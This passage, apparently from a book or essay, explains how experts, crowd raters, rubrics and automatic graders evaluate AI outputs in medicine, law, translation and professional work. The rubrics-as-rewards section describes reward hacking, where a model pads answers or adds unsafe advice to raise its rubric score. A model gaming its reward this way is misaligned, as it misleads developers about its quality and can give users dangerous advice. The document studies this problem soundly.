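A good reference answer therefore moves the expert's work from grading to writing. The expert spends an hour writing it, and any number of graders can reuse it. The experiment doesn't show whether crowd raters could replace the finance professionals, because the graders always had both the knowledge and the reference. Crowd raters could probably do much of the work, since comparing a response's final figure with $7,875 is far easier than calculating it.

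### What experts notice without an answer key

A reference answer is less useful when a question has many good answers. A response can differ from the reference and still be right, or agree with it and still leave out something the particular user needed. The grader then has to decide which differences matter.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to compare pairs of answers to questions from two Reddit forums. Each expert had at least a bachelor's degree in the field and some work experience in it. They spent 15 to 30 minutes on each pair and wrote a paragraph justifying each choice. They made 260 judgements on 140 pairs and earned $3.25 per judgement, or $6.50 to $13 an hour.

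The researchers then compared 50 of these justifications with 50 that crowd raters had written about WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web. The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of their justifications, and the crowd raters in 20 of theirs. Completeness was the deciding factor in 12 cases for the experts and six for the crowd raters. The crowd raters were much more likely to base their choice on whether an answer was concise or gave specific details, which anyone can judge by reading it. Both groups cared equally about whether an answer was easy to follow, which was the most common deciding factor for both.

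Completeness is probably the hardest quality to judge without domain knowledge. One question was why men go bald on top but keep the hair at the sides. The expert preferred an answer that covered hormones and the environment to one that covered only one theory, and added that both had left out genetics. A crowd rater could check every sentence in both answers against a source and still miss this omission, because nothing in the text points to the missing cause.

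The comparison between experts and crowd raters is rough because they judged different questions and different models. The crowd raters' justifications were also optional and about a third as long, which left less room for reasons, though length doesn't explain why crowd raters gave more weight to conciseness. The experts may also have had surface preferences. Always picking the longer answer would have matched their choices 68% of the time, but longer answers may have been more complete.

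Experts also disagreed about which answer was better. Xu and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the experts weighed accuracy, completeness and clarity, rather than to mistakes, and recommend asking about each quality separately. Overall, the experts preferred GPT-3's answers to popular human answers 62% of the time, but they did so 90% of the time in economics and law and 24% of the time in history.

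If experts judge answers differently from crowd raters, an automatic grader might agree more with either group. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, tested this with ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each expert compared 25 pairs of answers in their own field, such as diet advice for someone with an allergy, and explained every choice. GPT-4 and ten lay raters per field judged the same pairs.

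| Agreement on which answer is better overall | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with lay raters | 80% | 80% |

GPT-4 agreed with the lay raters more often than with the experts. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that this is because developers train such models mostly on lay people's preferences, which is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it. The sample is also small. GPT-4's agreement rates are all multiples of 4%, which is consistent with each of the 25 pairs counting once. If so, the gap between 64% and 80% is four pairs.

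The written explanations are more informative than the percentages. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the user what condition they probably had, based on a couple of vague symptoms. The psychologist had seen patients who had searched their symptoms online, and expected such a user to arrive with a fixed and possibly mistaken idea of themselves. A dietitian objected that another answer did not stress the dangers of a ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes. GPT-4 often overlooked problems like these. It also tended to treat more detail as greater clarity, while the experts worried that too much detail would overwhelm a client. The experts were judging what a person would do after reading the answer, which requires knowledge of clients as well as of nutrition or psychology.

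All of these raters still chose the better of two answers, so a psychologist who found both harmful could say so only in the written explanation.

### Ranking a day's work

In most of these studies, the output was a few paragraphs long. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) extended expert grading to the documents, spreadsheets and slide decks that professionals produce at work. OpenAI built the benchmark around 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, engineers and journalists, in the nine largest sectors of the American economy.

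OpenAI recruited people with at least four years in their occupation (the average was 14) and required an interview, a background check, training and a quiz. It accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. These experts turned their own past work into tasks. Each task included a request, usually with reference files, and the finished work that a professional had delivered. A task took a professional about seven hours on average. Reviewers checked each task about five times, partly to confirm that someone else in the occupation could complete it from the information given.

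Experts from the relevant occupation graded the results for the 220 tasks that OpenAI published. Each grader read the request and the files, then ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables and justified the ranking in writing. A comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders compared each attempt with the professional's version. Few other organisations could afford to pay experts for that many comparisons, which came to nine per task and 1,980 per model.

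Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 results, matched or beat the professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, but the graders' reasons remain useful because they show how one win rate can combine quite different strengths. Claude did especially well on appearance, such as page formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. A client who wanted correct numbers would therefore need a different ranking from one who wanted a polished presentation.

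The original comparisons recorded every loss the same way, however bad it was, so OpenAI asked other experts to rate GPT-5's work in absolute terms on a sample of the tasks it had lost. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% "catastrophic", which covered failures such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. About half were "acceptable but subpar", meaning the work was usable but the professional's was better. In the remaining 23%, the second expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's.

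Agreement between graders needs some care to interpret. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts H₁ and H₂ is

agreement = 1 - |H₁ - H₂|

so a win and a tie count as half agreeing. On this measure, experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. OpenAI also trained an automatic grader, based on GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time.

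A gap of five points matters more once chance agreement is subtracted. Chance agreement is 50% for graders who never declare a tie and about 56% for graders who choose at random among all three verdicts. The experts are 15 to 21 points above chance and the automatic grader is 10 to 16 points above it, so the automatic grader achieves between two-thirds and three-quarters of the experts' margin.

The automatic grader also agreed less with the experts on OpenAI's own strongest models, which is where a developer would most want to use it. This fits other evidence that language models favour their own outputs. Both kinds of agreement were highest for the least capable models, because graders can easily tell their work from a professional's. OpenAI recommends human experts as the main method and describes its automatic grader as an experimental substitute.

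The blinding was imperfect too. OpenAI removed model names from the files but didn't change the style or content. Its own models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. A grader who recognised a machine's style could have marked the work up or down while still checking it just as carefully. The researchers didn't measure how often graders guessed correctly, so the size and direction of any bias are unknown. OpenAI was also testing its own products, but its graders ranked a competitor first, which is some reassurance that they weren't favouring OpenAI.

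The tasks are more clearly defined than most jobs. Each request contained everything needed to do the work, and the model had a single attempt with no chance to ask questions. When OpenAI cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. An employer therefore can't infer from a high win rate on the full requests how a model would handle the vaguer instructions people often give one another.

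### When only a few people can grade

Each GDPval occupation has thousands of members, so OpenAI could find several graders for every task, but perhaps only a handful of people have thought about a given new research question for long enough to recognise a good answer. Scientific conferences rely on volunteer reviewers from the same broad field, whose verdicts are unreliable. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on roughly a quarter of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

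*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a "shadow evaluation", in which researchers review an AI agent's attempt to answer a question from their own unpublished work. Kirgis and colleagues took two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, and gave the central question of each to an agent, a language model that carries out long tasks by itself using tools such as a web browser and a code editor. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 worth of model use to answer the question and write a paper. The researchers who had written the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer because it wasn't online, and the reviewers had already spent months on the problem.

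Both papers clearly failed. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on the personas that language models adopt scored 2, and the paper on detecting dataset drift scored 1. The reviewers rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. Repeating the drift question with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced many of the same faults.

Months of familiarity with the research questions helped the reviewers find flaws in the agents' work. In the drift study, the agent tested a few possible warning signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the question, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. In the personas study, the reviewer complained that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the personality traits it tested. The reviewers were also impressed by the literature reviews, thought that the agents' first ideas resembled their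 own, and found a few minor results interesting.

AI reviewers had already raised many of the same objections while the agents were working, but they listed the serious flaws among many trivial ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents' own reviewer mostly returned a "weak reject", which was milder than the human experts' verdict, and one outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. As with the dietitians and psychologists, much of what the experts added was knowing which flaws mattered. This doesn't show whether the AI reviewers could recognise good research, because neither paper was good and a reviewer who rejected everything would have seemed just as accurate.

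The method has obvious weaknesses. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the evaluation. Each paper had too few reviewers to measure inter-rater agreement. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge most of this, and also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement by AI is imminent. They published the reviews so that others could check them.

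These biases probably didn't decide the outcome, because both papers also broke the conference's page limit and would have been rejected without review. They would matter much more for a strong paper. If an agent answered the question well using an approach the authors had tried and abandoned, the authors grading it would have spent months on a rival answer, and few other people would know enough to overrule them.

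## Rubrics, error marking and side-by-side comparison

In a side-by-side comparison, an expert who has to pick the better of two harmful answers can't record that both are harmful. Rubrics and error annotation allow this. With a rubric, the rater scores an answer against criteria written in advance. With error annotation, the rater marks each mistake in the text and notes how serious it is. Crowd raters, experts and automatic graders can use all three methods.

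In the fever example, a children's doctor would choose answer B, which is curt but correct, over answer A, which is kind and recommends paracetamol, a sponge-down and a two-day wait. The record would contain only that choice.

### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric for the fever question might look like this (the points are invented):

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
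| Tells the parent to seek urgent medical advice now | +10 | No | Yes |
| Warns against paracetamol at this age | +6 | No | Yes |
| Lists signs that call for an ambulance | +5 | No | No |
| Has a kind tone | +4 | Yes | No |
| Recommends paracetamol | −8 | Yes | No |
| Recommends sponging the baby down | −3 | Yes | No |

The score is the total for every criterion the answer meets, including the negative ones, divided by the total of the positive points:

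score = (points for all criteria met)/(sum of all positive points)

The positive points add up to 25. Answer A earns 4 for its tone and loses 11, so it scores −7/25, or −0.28. Answer B scores 16/25, or 0.64. By these scores, B is good but incomplete, and A is worse than no answer, which would score zero.

OpenAI uses this formula in HealthBench, a 2025 medical benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the company worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to produce 5,000 conversations in 49 languages. Each conversation has its own rubric. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation.

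Doctors write the criteria, and an automatic grader, originally GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each one. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another, so the grader is about as reliable as a single doctor, though a single doctor may not be very reliable.

Negative points restore some of the information about stakes that preference labels leave out. Recall the assistant that wins on 95 of 100 questions and is dangerous on the other five. Suppose it scores 0.70 on the 95 questions and −0.28 on the five, while its rival scores 0.65 on all of them. With the penalties counted, their averages are nearly equal, at 0.651 and 0.650, despite the first assistant's 95 wins. But someone who looked only at the averages would still have no reason to avoid the dangerous assistant. OpenAI also reports how bad a model's worst answers are, which is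 more helpful in a case like this.

### What counts as a complete answer

A rubric can reward only what its writer thought of. The largest share of HealthBench's criteria, 39%, concerns completeness, and 33% concern accuracy, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a version of the benchmark that the UK's AI Security Institute maintains. The other criteria cover awareness of context, communication and following instructions.

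This may help to explain why doctors who wrote answers without AI help scored 0.13, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.60. Doctors who could build on answers from OpenAI's April 2025 models scored 0.48, about the same as the 0.49 those models scored alone. OpenAI cautions that doctors don't normally answer medical questions by writing chat messages, so the test doesn't show that a model gives better care.

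Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba found something similar with their own rubrics. Doctors from leading Chinese hospitals answered 285 cases, and a separate group of doctors checked the answers against 30 criteria per case. The answers met only 34% of the criteria. The cases were hard, because the researchers had dropped those on which existing models scored above 50%. Even so, if practising doctors meet only a third of the criteria that other doctors wrote, the rubric probably describes an exhaustive answer, and a low score doesn't mean that the advice was bad.

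Zheng and colleagues used the doctors' average to set a threshold. An answer that meets fewer than ten criteria gets no credit, and beyond that the credit rises in equal steps:

credit = max(0, criteria met − 9)/21

An answer that meets 20 of the 30 criteria gets 11/21, or 52%, instead of the 67% it would get from a simple average. This prevents a model from earning a respectable score by meeting scattered criteria. The 11 models tested met 39.6% to 52.1% of the criteria on average, but scored only 17.8% to 32.9% by this measure. But all 30 criteria count equally and there are no penalties for unsafe advice, so an answer could pass the threshold comfortably and still recommend a dangerous drug. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and leave weights and penalties to future work.

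### HealthBench Professional and the price of length

In 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests models on clinicians' work, including consultations, paperwork and medical research. It contains 525 conversations that doctors wrote while trying out a chatbot for clinicians, according to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model trained partly with rubrics. In about a third of the conversations, the doctors were looking for the chatbot's weaknesses. OpenAI also over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

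The new benchmark gave doctors a fairer chance by allowing them unlimited time and internet access. They scored 43.7 out of 100, while GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, or 59.0 when it ran inside OpenAI's product for clinicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The gap between doctors and models is much narrower than on the original HealthBench. Time and web access probably helped, but the two benchmarks differ in too many ways to be sure. Selecting conversations that are hard for models also lowers their scores relative to the doctors'.

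OpenAI also began to adjust scores for length. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so a model can raise its score by writing more. To estimate the size of this effect, OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and fitted a straight line, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains. The adjustment is

adjusted score = score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

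where c is 0.0000294 for HealthBench Professional and 0.0000784 for HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations from the original benchmark. A 4,000-character answer that scores 0.60 drops to 0.54 with the smaller penalty and to 0.44 with the larger one. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points. On HealthBench Professional, the adjustment comes before the averaging, and only the final average is limited to the range from 0 to 1, as *InclusionMed* (2026) describes.

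The size of the penalty shows how strongly each benchmark rewards length. An extra 500 characters costs 3.92 points on HealthBench Hard but only 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus, which uses 34 critical behaviours that doctors strongly agree on. This suggests that a short list of essentials gives a model less reason to pad its answers. (Recent models also score around 95 on HealthBench Consensus, though, so longer answers have little room to raise the score.)

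The adjustment is crude because it deducts the same number of points for 2,000 characters of useful warnings as for 2,000 characters of padding. It corrects a bias in the average score but can't identify which long answers deserved their points.

### Marking errors

Translators have long had a more direct way to record what is wrong with a text. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme that grew out of two European research projects, the rater highlights each error, gives it a category such as accuracy or style, and rates its severity. The score is the sum of the penalties, so lower is better. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, used these weights:

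| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Major: a real error of translation or grammar | 5 |
| Minor: a small imperfection | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral: a matter of opinion | 0 |
| Passage too garbled to mark | 25 |

A doctor could mark answer A in the same way. Recommending paracetamol and telling the parent to wait two days are major accuracy errors, at 5 penalty points each. The sponge-down is perhaps a minor error, at 1 point, which brings the total to 11. Answer B might get 1 penalty point for its brusque style.

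Unlike a rubric, the marks show exactly which sentences need to change, and the doctor can mark a mistake that nobody anticipated. Omissions are harder to mark. A translator can find what is missing by comparing the translation with the original, but answer A contains no passage to highlight for the missing warning signs. With a rubric, a grader can easily catch an omission if the rubric's writer listed the missing item.

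Choosing the weights also takes judgement. Freitag and colleagues, at Google, tried penalties from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and separating the systems. They also dropped the "critical" category that many MQM schemes place above "major", because what counts as critical often depends on the context. Leaving it out is reasonable for news articles, but in medical advice the paracetamol error would then be penalised no more than any other factual mistake. Anyone who has the marks can change the weights later without having the raters reread the texts.

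### Separating the rater from the form

Freitag and colleagues changed the rater and the form separately. They took news articles from a 2020 translation competition, with 1,418 passages from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English. For each language pair they collected ten translations of every passage, including two or three by people. Three groups then judged the translations:

- crowd raters, who scored each passage from 0 to 6;
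- six professional translators per language pair, who used the same scale;
- six other professionals per language pair, who marked errors with MQM.

All three groups could see the rest of the article. One group of professionals used the same scale as the crowd raters, so those two groups differ mainly in who did the rating. The two groups of professionals gave their verdicts in different forms. The table shows five of the ten Chinese-to-English translations, with their ranks in brackets.

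| Translation | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, error points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 5.09 (2) | 4.34 (1) | 3.43 (1) |
| Human B | 5.03 (7) | 4.29 (2) | 3.62 (2) |
| VolcTrans | 5.04 (5) | 4.03 (3) | 5.03 (3) |
| THUNLP | 5.11 (1) | 3.98 (7) | 5.34 (7) |
| Online-B | 4.83 (10) | 3.89 (10) | 5.85 (10) |

The crowd raters put a machine first and one of the human translations seventh. Both groups of professionals put the two human translations first. One can measure how well two rankings match with Spearman's rank correlation:

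ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²)/(n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. For all ten Chinese-to-English translations, the formula gives about 0.32 between the crowd's ranking and the ranking by error points, and above 0.99 between the two professional groups' rankings. For English to German, the figures are about 0.90 and 0.99.

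So the choice of rater changed the ranking far more than the choice of form. Noise may explain part of the crowd's poor results, since each passage got one crowd rating and three from the professionals. The crowd raters also used a narrower part of the scale. In English to German, their average scores for the ten translations differed by less than half a point, while the professionals' differed by 1.8 points.

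Even when professionals reach the same ranking with a simple scale, marking errors helps explain that ranking. In Chinese to English, minor errors added 0.74 points per passage to the error score of the better human translation and 0.79 to that of the best machine translation. Major errors added 2.71 and 4.26, so they accounted for nearly all of the gap. A developer could learn what to fix from this breakdown, but not from an average rating of 4.03 out of 6.

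Translation systems have improved a lot since this study, so their remaining errors are likely to be subtler. This probably makes it more important now that untrained raters were found to struggle to tell good translations apart.

### Lawyers with and without a rubric

Professionals can react to anything in the text when they rate it on a scale or mark errors, whereas a rubric directs their attention to a list of criteria. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lawyers judged the same kinds of documents with rubrics and by comparison, and this time the form of judgment mattered a great deal.

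The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, took 30 tasks from a private benchmark belonging to Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. The tasks included outlining a reply brief and drafting a checklist for closing a sale of shares. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, and other experts had reviewed it. The rubrics had 2 to 26 criteria each, some of them negative.

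To test which form worked better, Yang and colleagues needed to know which outputs were better without relying on either form, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write outputs at three levels. Its instructions named six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance), all set to the same level: "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". They generated 50 versions for each task at each level. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience considered the differences realistic for the work of junior lawyers.

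Fifty-one practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judged the outputs. For each task, a lawyer was given three outputs, one from each level, and either scored them with the rubric or compared them in pairs. The lawyer then switched methods for the next task. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

| Measure | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
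| Share of pairs in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Chance is unlikely to explain either difference in accuracy. The 95% confidence interval is 0.494 to 1.021 for the gap in rank correlation and 6.7 to 18.6 percentage points for the gap in the share of pairs. Comparison took about 40% as long, even though the lawyer had two documents to consider.

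The lawyers' individual choices matched the intended order only 66.9% of the time, but the correlation was 0.908 because Yang and colleagues combined all the choices for a task with the Bradley-Terry formula before calculating it. There were about 17 choices for each pair of levels. If each choice is independently right 66.9% of the time, the majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time, by the same calculation as for the nine raters earlier. Anyone who has only one lawyer should expect accuracy closer to 66.9%.

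The rubrics' criteria barely distinguished better outputs from worse ones, and pooling didn't help because the problem wasn't noise. When Yang and colleagues compared outputs of different levels on individual criteria, both got the same points about three-quarters of the time. When the points differed, the better output scored higher only slightly more often than the worse one (13.3% against 11.1% when comparing "excellent" with "good" outputs). A criterion that checks whether a memo mentions a particular clause, for example, gives a passing mention the same point as a careful analysis. Most of the criteria the researchers examined related to the six qualities, but mainly to completeness. Other rubrics might have done better, so the experiment is stronger evidence against these rubrics than against rubrics in general.

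Eight automatic graders showed the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, put 89.0% of the pairs in the intended order using side-by-side comparison and 46.5% using the rubric.

### How much of the preference was for length

"Excellent" documents typically had about twice as many words as "intermediate" ones, and the higher-level output was longer in 99.3% of the pairs. A rater who always chose the longer document would have been more accurate than every lawyer and every automatic grader in the study.

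The lawyers evidently didn't do that, or they would have matched the intended order far more than 66.9% of the time. But they can't have read everything closely either. In half of the pairs, the two documents differed by about 600 words or more, and most people would need over two minutes to read the extra words alone. (Each document appeared in two of the three comparisons, so the lawyers had already seen some of the text.)

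Yang and colleagues tested the effect of length by reversing the length difference between the two outputs. They kept the "excellent" output and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than it by as much as it had been shorter. If the "excellent" document had 2,000 words and the "intermediate" one 1,000, the new version had about 3,000. Twelve of the original lawyers returned and made 300 of these comparisons. They preferred the "excellent" output 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% on the original pairs.

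To separate length from everything else, the researchers assumed that being longer helps the "excellent" output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it:

p(before) = 0.5 + Q + L

p(after) = 0.5 + Q − L

L is the part of the advantage associated with length, and Q is the rest. Subtracting one equation from the other gives L = (70.3 − 43.7)/2, or 13.3 percentage points, which leaves 7.0 points for Q. About 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance was therefore associated with length. For documents of equal length, the predicted win rate is 57%, not far above the 54.2% for rubrics. With only 12 lawyers, the estimate is rough, and the share associated with other qualities could be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

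These figures suggest, but don't prove, that the lawyers were biased toward longer documents. The new documents came from instructions to write less well, and their extra words were there to meet a target. If the lawyers had rewarded substance alone, it's hard to see why the "excellent" documents would have fallen below 50%. But a thorough legal memo often has to be longer, and the study can't rule out that the lawyers preferred the longer rewrites because they contained better analysis. The rewriting may also have changed more than the length.

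### Following the prompt and being correct

Even with length set aside, JudgmentBench measures how well raters recover the levels the researchers asked for. Legal correctness is not one of the six qualities. A lawyer might see that an "excellent" memo analyses the wrong deadline in great depth, and choose an "intermediate" one that gives the right deadline in a sentence. That choice would lower the score for side-by-side comparison.

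The rubrics deducted points for invented facts and irrelevant material. When GPT-5.4 applied them, the average points earned rose from 9.4 at the lowest level to 9.9 at the middle level and 10.3 at the highest, but average deductions also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0. The totals were therefore nearly flat, at about 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. If those deductions were correct, the more ambitious documents contained more mistakes and did not deserve a higher rank. However, deductions made little difference to the lawyers' own rubric scores, so GPT-5.4 may have deducted too much from long documents.

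The most experienced lawyers also agreed least often with the intended order. Those with four to seven years of practice chose the higher-level output in 74.3% of pairs, compared with 55.7% for those with 20 years or more. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference could be due to chance, or senior lawyers may value something the prompt didn't ask for, such as brevity.

The study is good evidence that experts can make comparisons quickly and that many comparisons together give a stable ranking, but it can't show that the ranking puts correct work first. GDPval's comparisons took over an hour each, which at least gave graders time to check the work.

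### Rubrics as training rewards

Developers also use rubrics to train models. An automatic grader scores each answer against the rubric, and that score becomes the reward, replacing a reward model's prediction of what raters would like. This method seems to fix a weakness of preference labels, because the reward depends on stated criteria that anyone can inspect. It also extends reinforcement learning to questions with no single right answer.

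According to Yang and colleagues, Gunjal and colleagues got better models in medicine and science in *Rubrics as Rewards* by using rubrics than by using graders who gave a direct rating or compared answers with a reference. Yang and colleagues also cite work by Viswanathan and colleagues in which checklists taught models to follow instructions better than preference-trained reward models did. Yang and colleagues caution that this research often assumes a rubric generated from a reference answer is about as informative as one written by an expert. That assumption is less likely to hold in law, where experts dispute the reference answers themselves.

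Writing a rubric for every training question takes a lot of expert time. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reduces the work by grouping similar HealthBench criteria and condensing them into 29 general ones that can apply to new questions. Two experts checked 500 of the groupings and found 95% of them accurate. General criteria save time, but one that covers every question about medication is unlikely to include details such as that six-week-olds shouldn't have paracetamol.

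KMed-31B's training used rubrics for open-ended medical questions. At first, an automatic grader used a rubric to give each answer one overall rating. In a later stage, a language model wrote new criteria for each question after reading answers from the model in training and four other models. The reward was then the weighted share of these criteria that an answer met. The developers combined the resulting model with others they had trained on questions with fixed answers.

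The final model did very well on HealthBench Hard until the developers adjusted for length. These scores are for models answering without a separate reasoning stage, with GPT-5-mini as the grader:

| Model | Unadjusted | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.87 | 25.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B, its starting point | 22.95 | 18.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.59 | 41.21 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.29 | 31.97 |

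With the length penalty applied, KMed-31B drops from first place to third. Its gain over its starting point shrinks from 18.9 points to 6.8, so nearly two-thirds of the improvement was associated with longer answers, which averaged about 4,100 characters. On HealthBench Professional, where the length penalty is smaller, the gain shrinks only from 12.3 points to 8.9. The training therefore seems to have taught the model more than to write longer answers, though how much more depends on whether OpenAI's penalties are right. The rubrics' contribution is also unclear, because the model first learned from example answers and the final step mixed in other training.

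A model can score higher on rubrics without gaining medical knowledge. KMed-31B's scores on four multiple-choice tests changed by a few points at most. When its developers instead trained a single model on all the rewards at once, it kept about 90% of the improvement on the two HealthBench tests but fell roughly three points below the starting model on MedXpertQA, a test of difficult examination questions. Here too the starting points differed, so the rubrics may not have caused the drop.

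The fever rubric shows how a model could exploit this kind of reward. Suppose an answer kindly tells the parent to ring the urgent line, warns against paracetamol, lists the danger signs, and then suggests a small dose of paracetamol while they wait. It meets all four positive criteria and one negative one, so it scores (25 − 8)/25, or 0.68, more than the safe but curt answer B, at 0.64. The reward in KMed-31B's later stage used only positive weights. Scored that way, the self-contradictory answer would get full marks. A rubric writer who anticipates the mistake can prevent this by adding a criterion for *not* recommending paracetamol.

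The *KMed-31B Technical Report* cites two other 2026 papers on this problem, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud et al.) and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (Liu et al.). KMed-31B itself is weaker evidence of exploitation because its developers didn't limit answer length or ask people whether the longer answers were more useful. The drop after adjustment could therefore reflect padding, helpful detail that the formula penalises, or both.

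## How far experts agree with one another

Even with a rubric, graders have to judge whether an answer meets each criterion. Suppose a criterion is "tells the parent to seek urgent medical advice now", and an answer tells the parent of a feverish baby to ring the family doctor this afternoon. One children's doctor might say the answer meets the criterion, and another might say it doesn't. If the researchers asked only the first doctor, her judgment would become the gold label, and the second doctor's would be wrong by definition.

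His "no" could have several causes, three of which Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein name in their book *Noise* (2021). He may be stricter than she is about everything (*level noise*). They may be equally strict on average but differ over particular cases (*pattern noise*), because he has seen babies get worse within hours and she worries more about drugs. He may be inconsistent, and would have said "yes" on another day (*occasion noise*). Both verdicts may also be defensible, since "urgent" means different things in a family practice and an emergency department.

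How to reduce disagreement between experts depends on its cause. Researchers can correct for differences in strictness by comparing each verdict with that rater's average, and they can reduce the effect of inconsistency by hiring more raters. Neither method resolves disagreement about what a term like "urgent" means.

### Doctors grading the same answers

HealthBench includes 60,896 verdicts from 186 doctors. Each verdict records whether a model's answer met one of 34 criteria, and usually two doctors judged each case, meaning the same answer against the same criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that the doctors disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

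The totals allow a rough estimate of kappa. About 22% of pairs of verdicts differ, so observed agreement is 0.78. The doctors said "met" 77% of the time, and two doctors who said "met" that often at random would agree with probability

pe = 0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.646

kappa ≈ (0.780 − 0.646)/(1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.38

This is only a guide, because it treats all doctors and all criteria alike.

Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a statistical model to find where the disagreement came from. In the model, each verdict is the sum of an overall average, an adjustment for the doctor, an adjustment for the criterion, and a remainder.

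| Source | Share of the variance in verdicts |
|---|---|
| The doctor | 2.4% |
| The criterion | 15.8% |
| The remainder, at the level of the individual case | 81.8% |

Differences in how strictly doctors grade account for little of their disagreement. Leaving out the votes of seven doctors with unusual grading patterns lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The grading criterion affects how often answers pass, but it explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether doctors disagree.

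Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remaining 81.8% of the variance as pattern noise (disagreement over particular cases) plus occasion noise (inconsistency). That overstates the noise, because their model doesn't adjust for the individual answer, so the 81.8% also includes real differences that both doctors noticed, such as one answer giving the emergency number and another leaving it out. For yes-or-no verdicts, disagreement adds half its rate to the variance. Here that is 0.11 out of about 0.18, or roughly 60%. So a little under 60 of the 81.8 points are disagreement, and a little over 20 are real differences between answers. Even on this lower estimate, the two kinds of noise together are more than 20 times as large as the differences in strictness.

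The data can't show how much of this disagreement comes from doctors being inconsistent with themselves, since no doctor judged the same case twice, but it may be a lot. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study by Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia (abnormal cells that aren't cancer), they repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

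### Missing facts and medical uncertainty

As part of HealthBench, doctors had also agreed on labels for the kind of uncertainty in some questions. Borgohain and Mariathas used these labels to see which questions the graders disagreed on.

| Type of question | Cases in which doctors split | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% | (baseline) |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
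| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds that doctors disagree (the chance of disagreement divided by the chance of agreement) are about two and a half times as high when the question leaves out information. If a parent writes "my baby" without giving an age, for example, one doctor might picture a newborn and another a toddler, and they would judge the same advice differently.

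More surprisingly, genuine medical uncertainty made no difference to how much doctors disagreed. This may be because many criteria are about whether an answer admits uncertainty, and doctors can agree on that even if they would choose different treatments. Criteria about hedging had the lowest disagreement of HealthBench's seven groups, at 19.2%, but this supports the explanation only indirectly.

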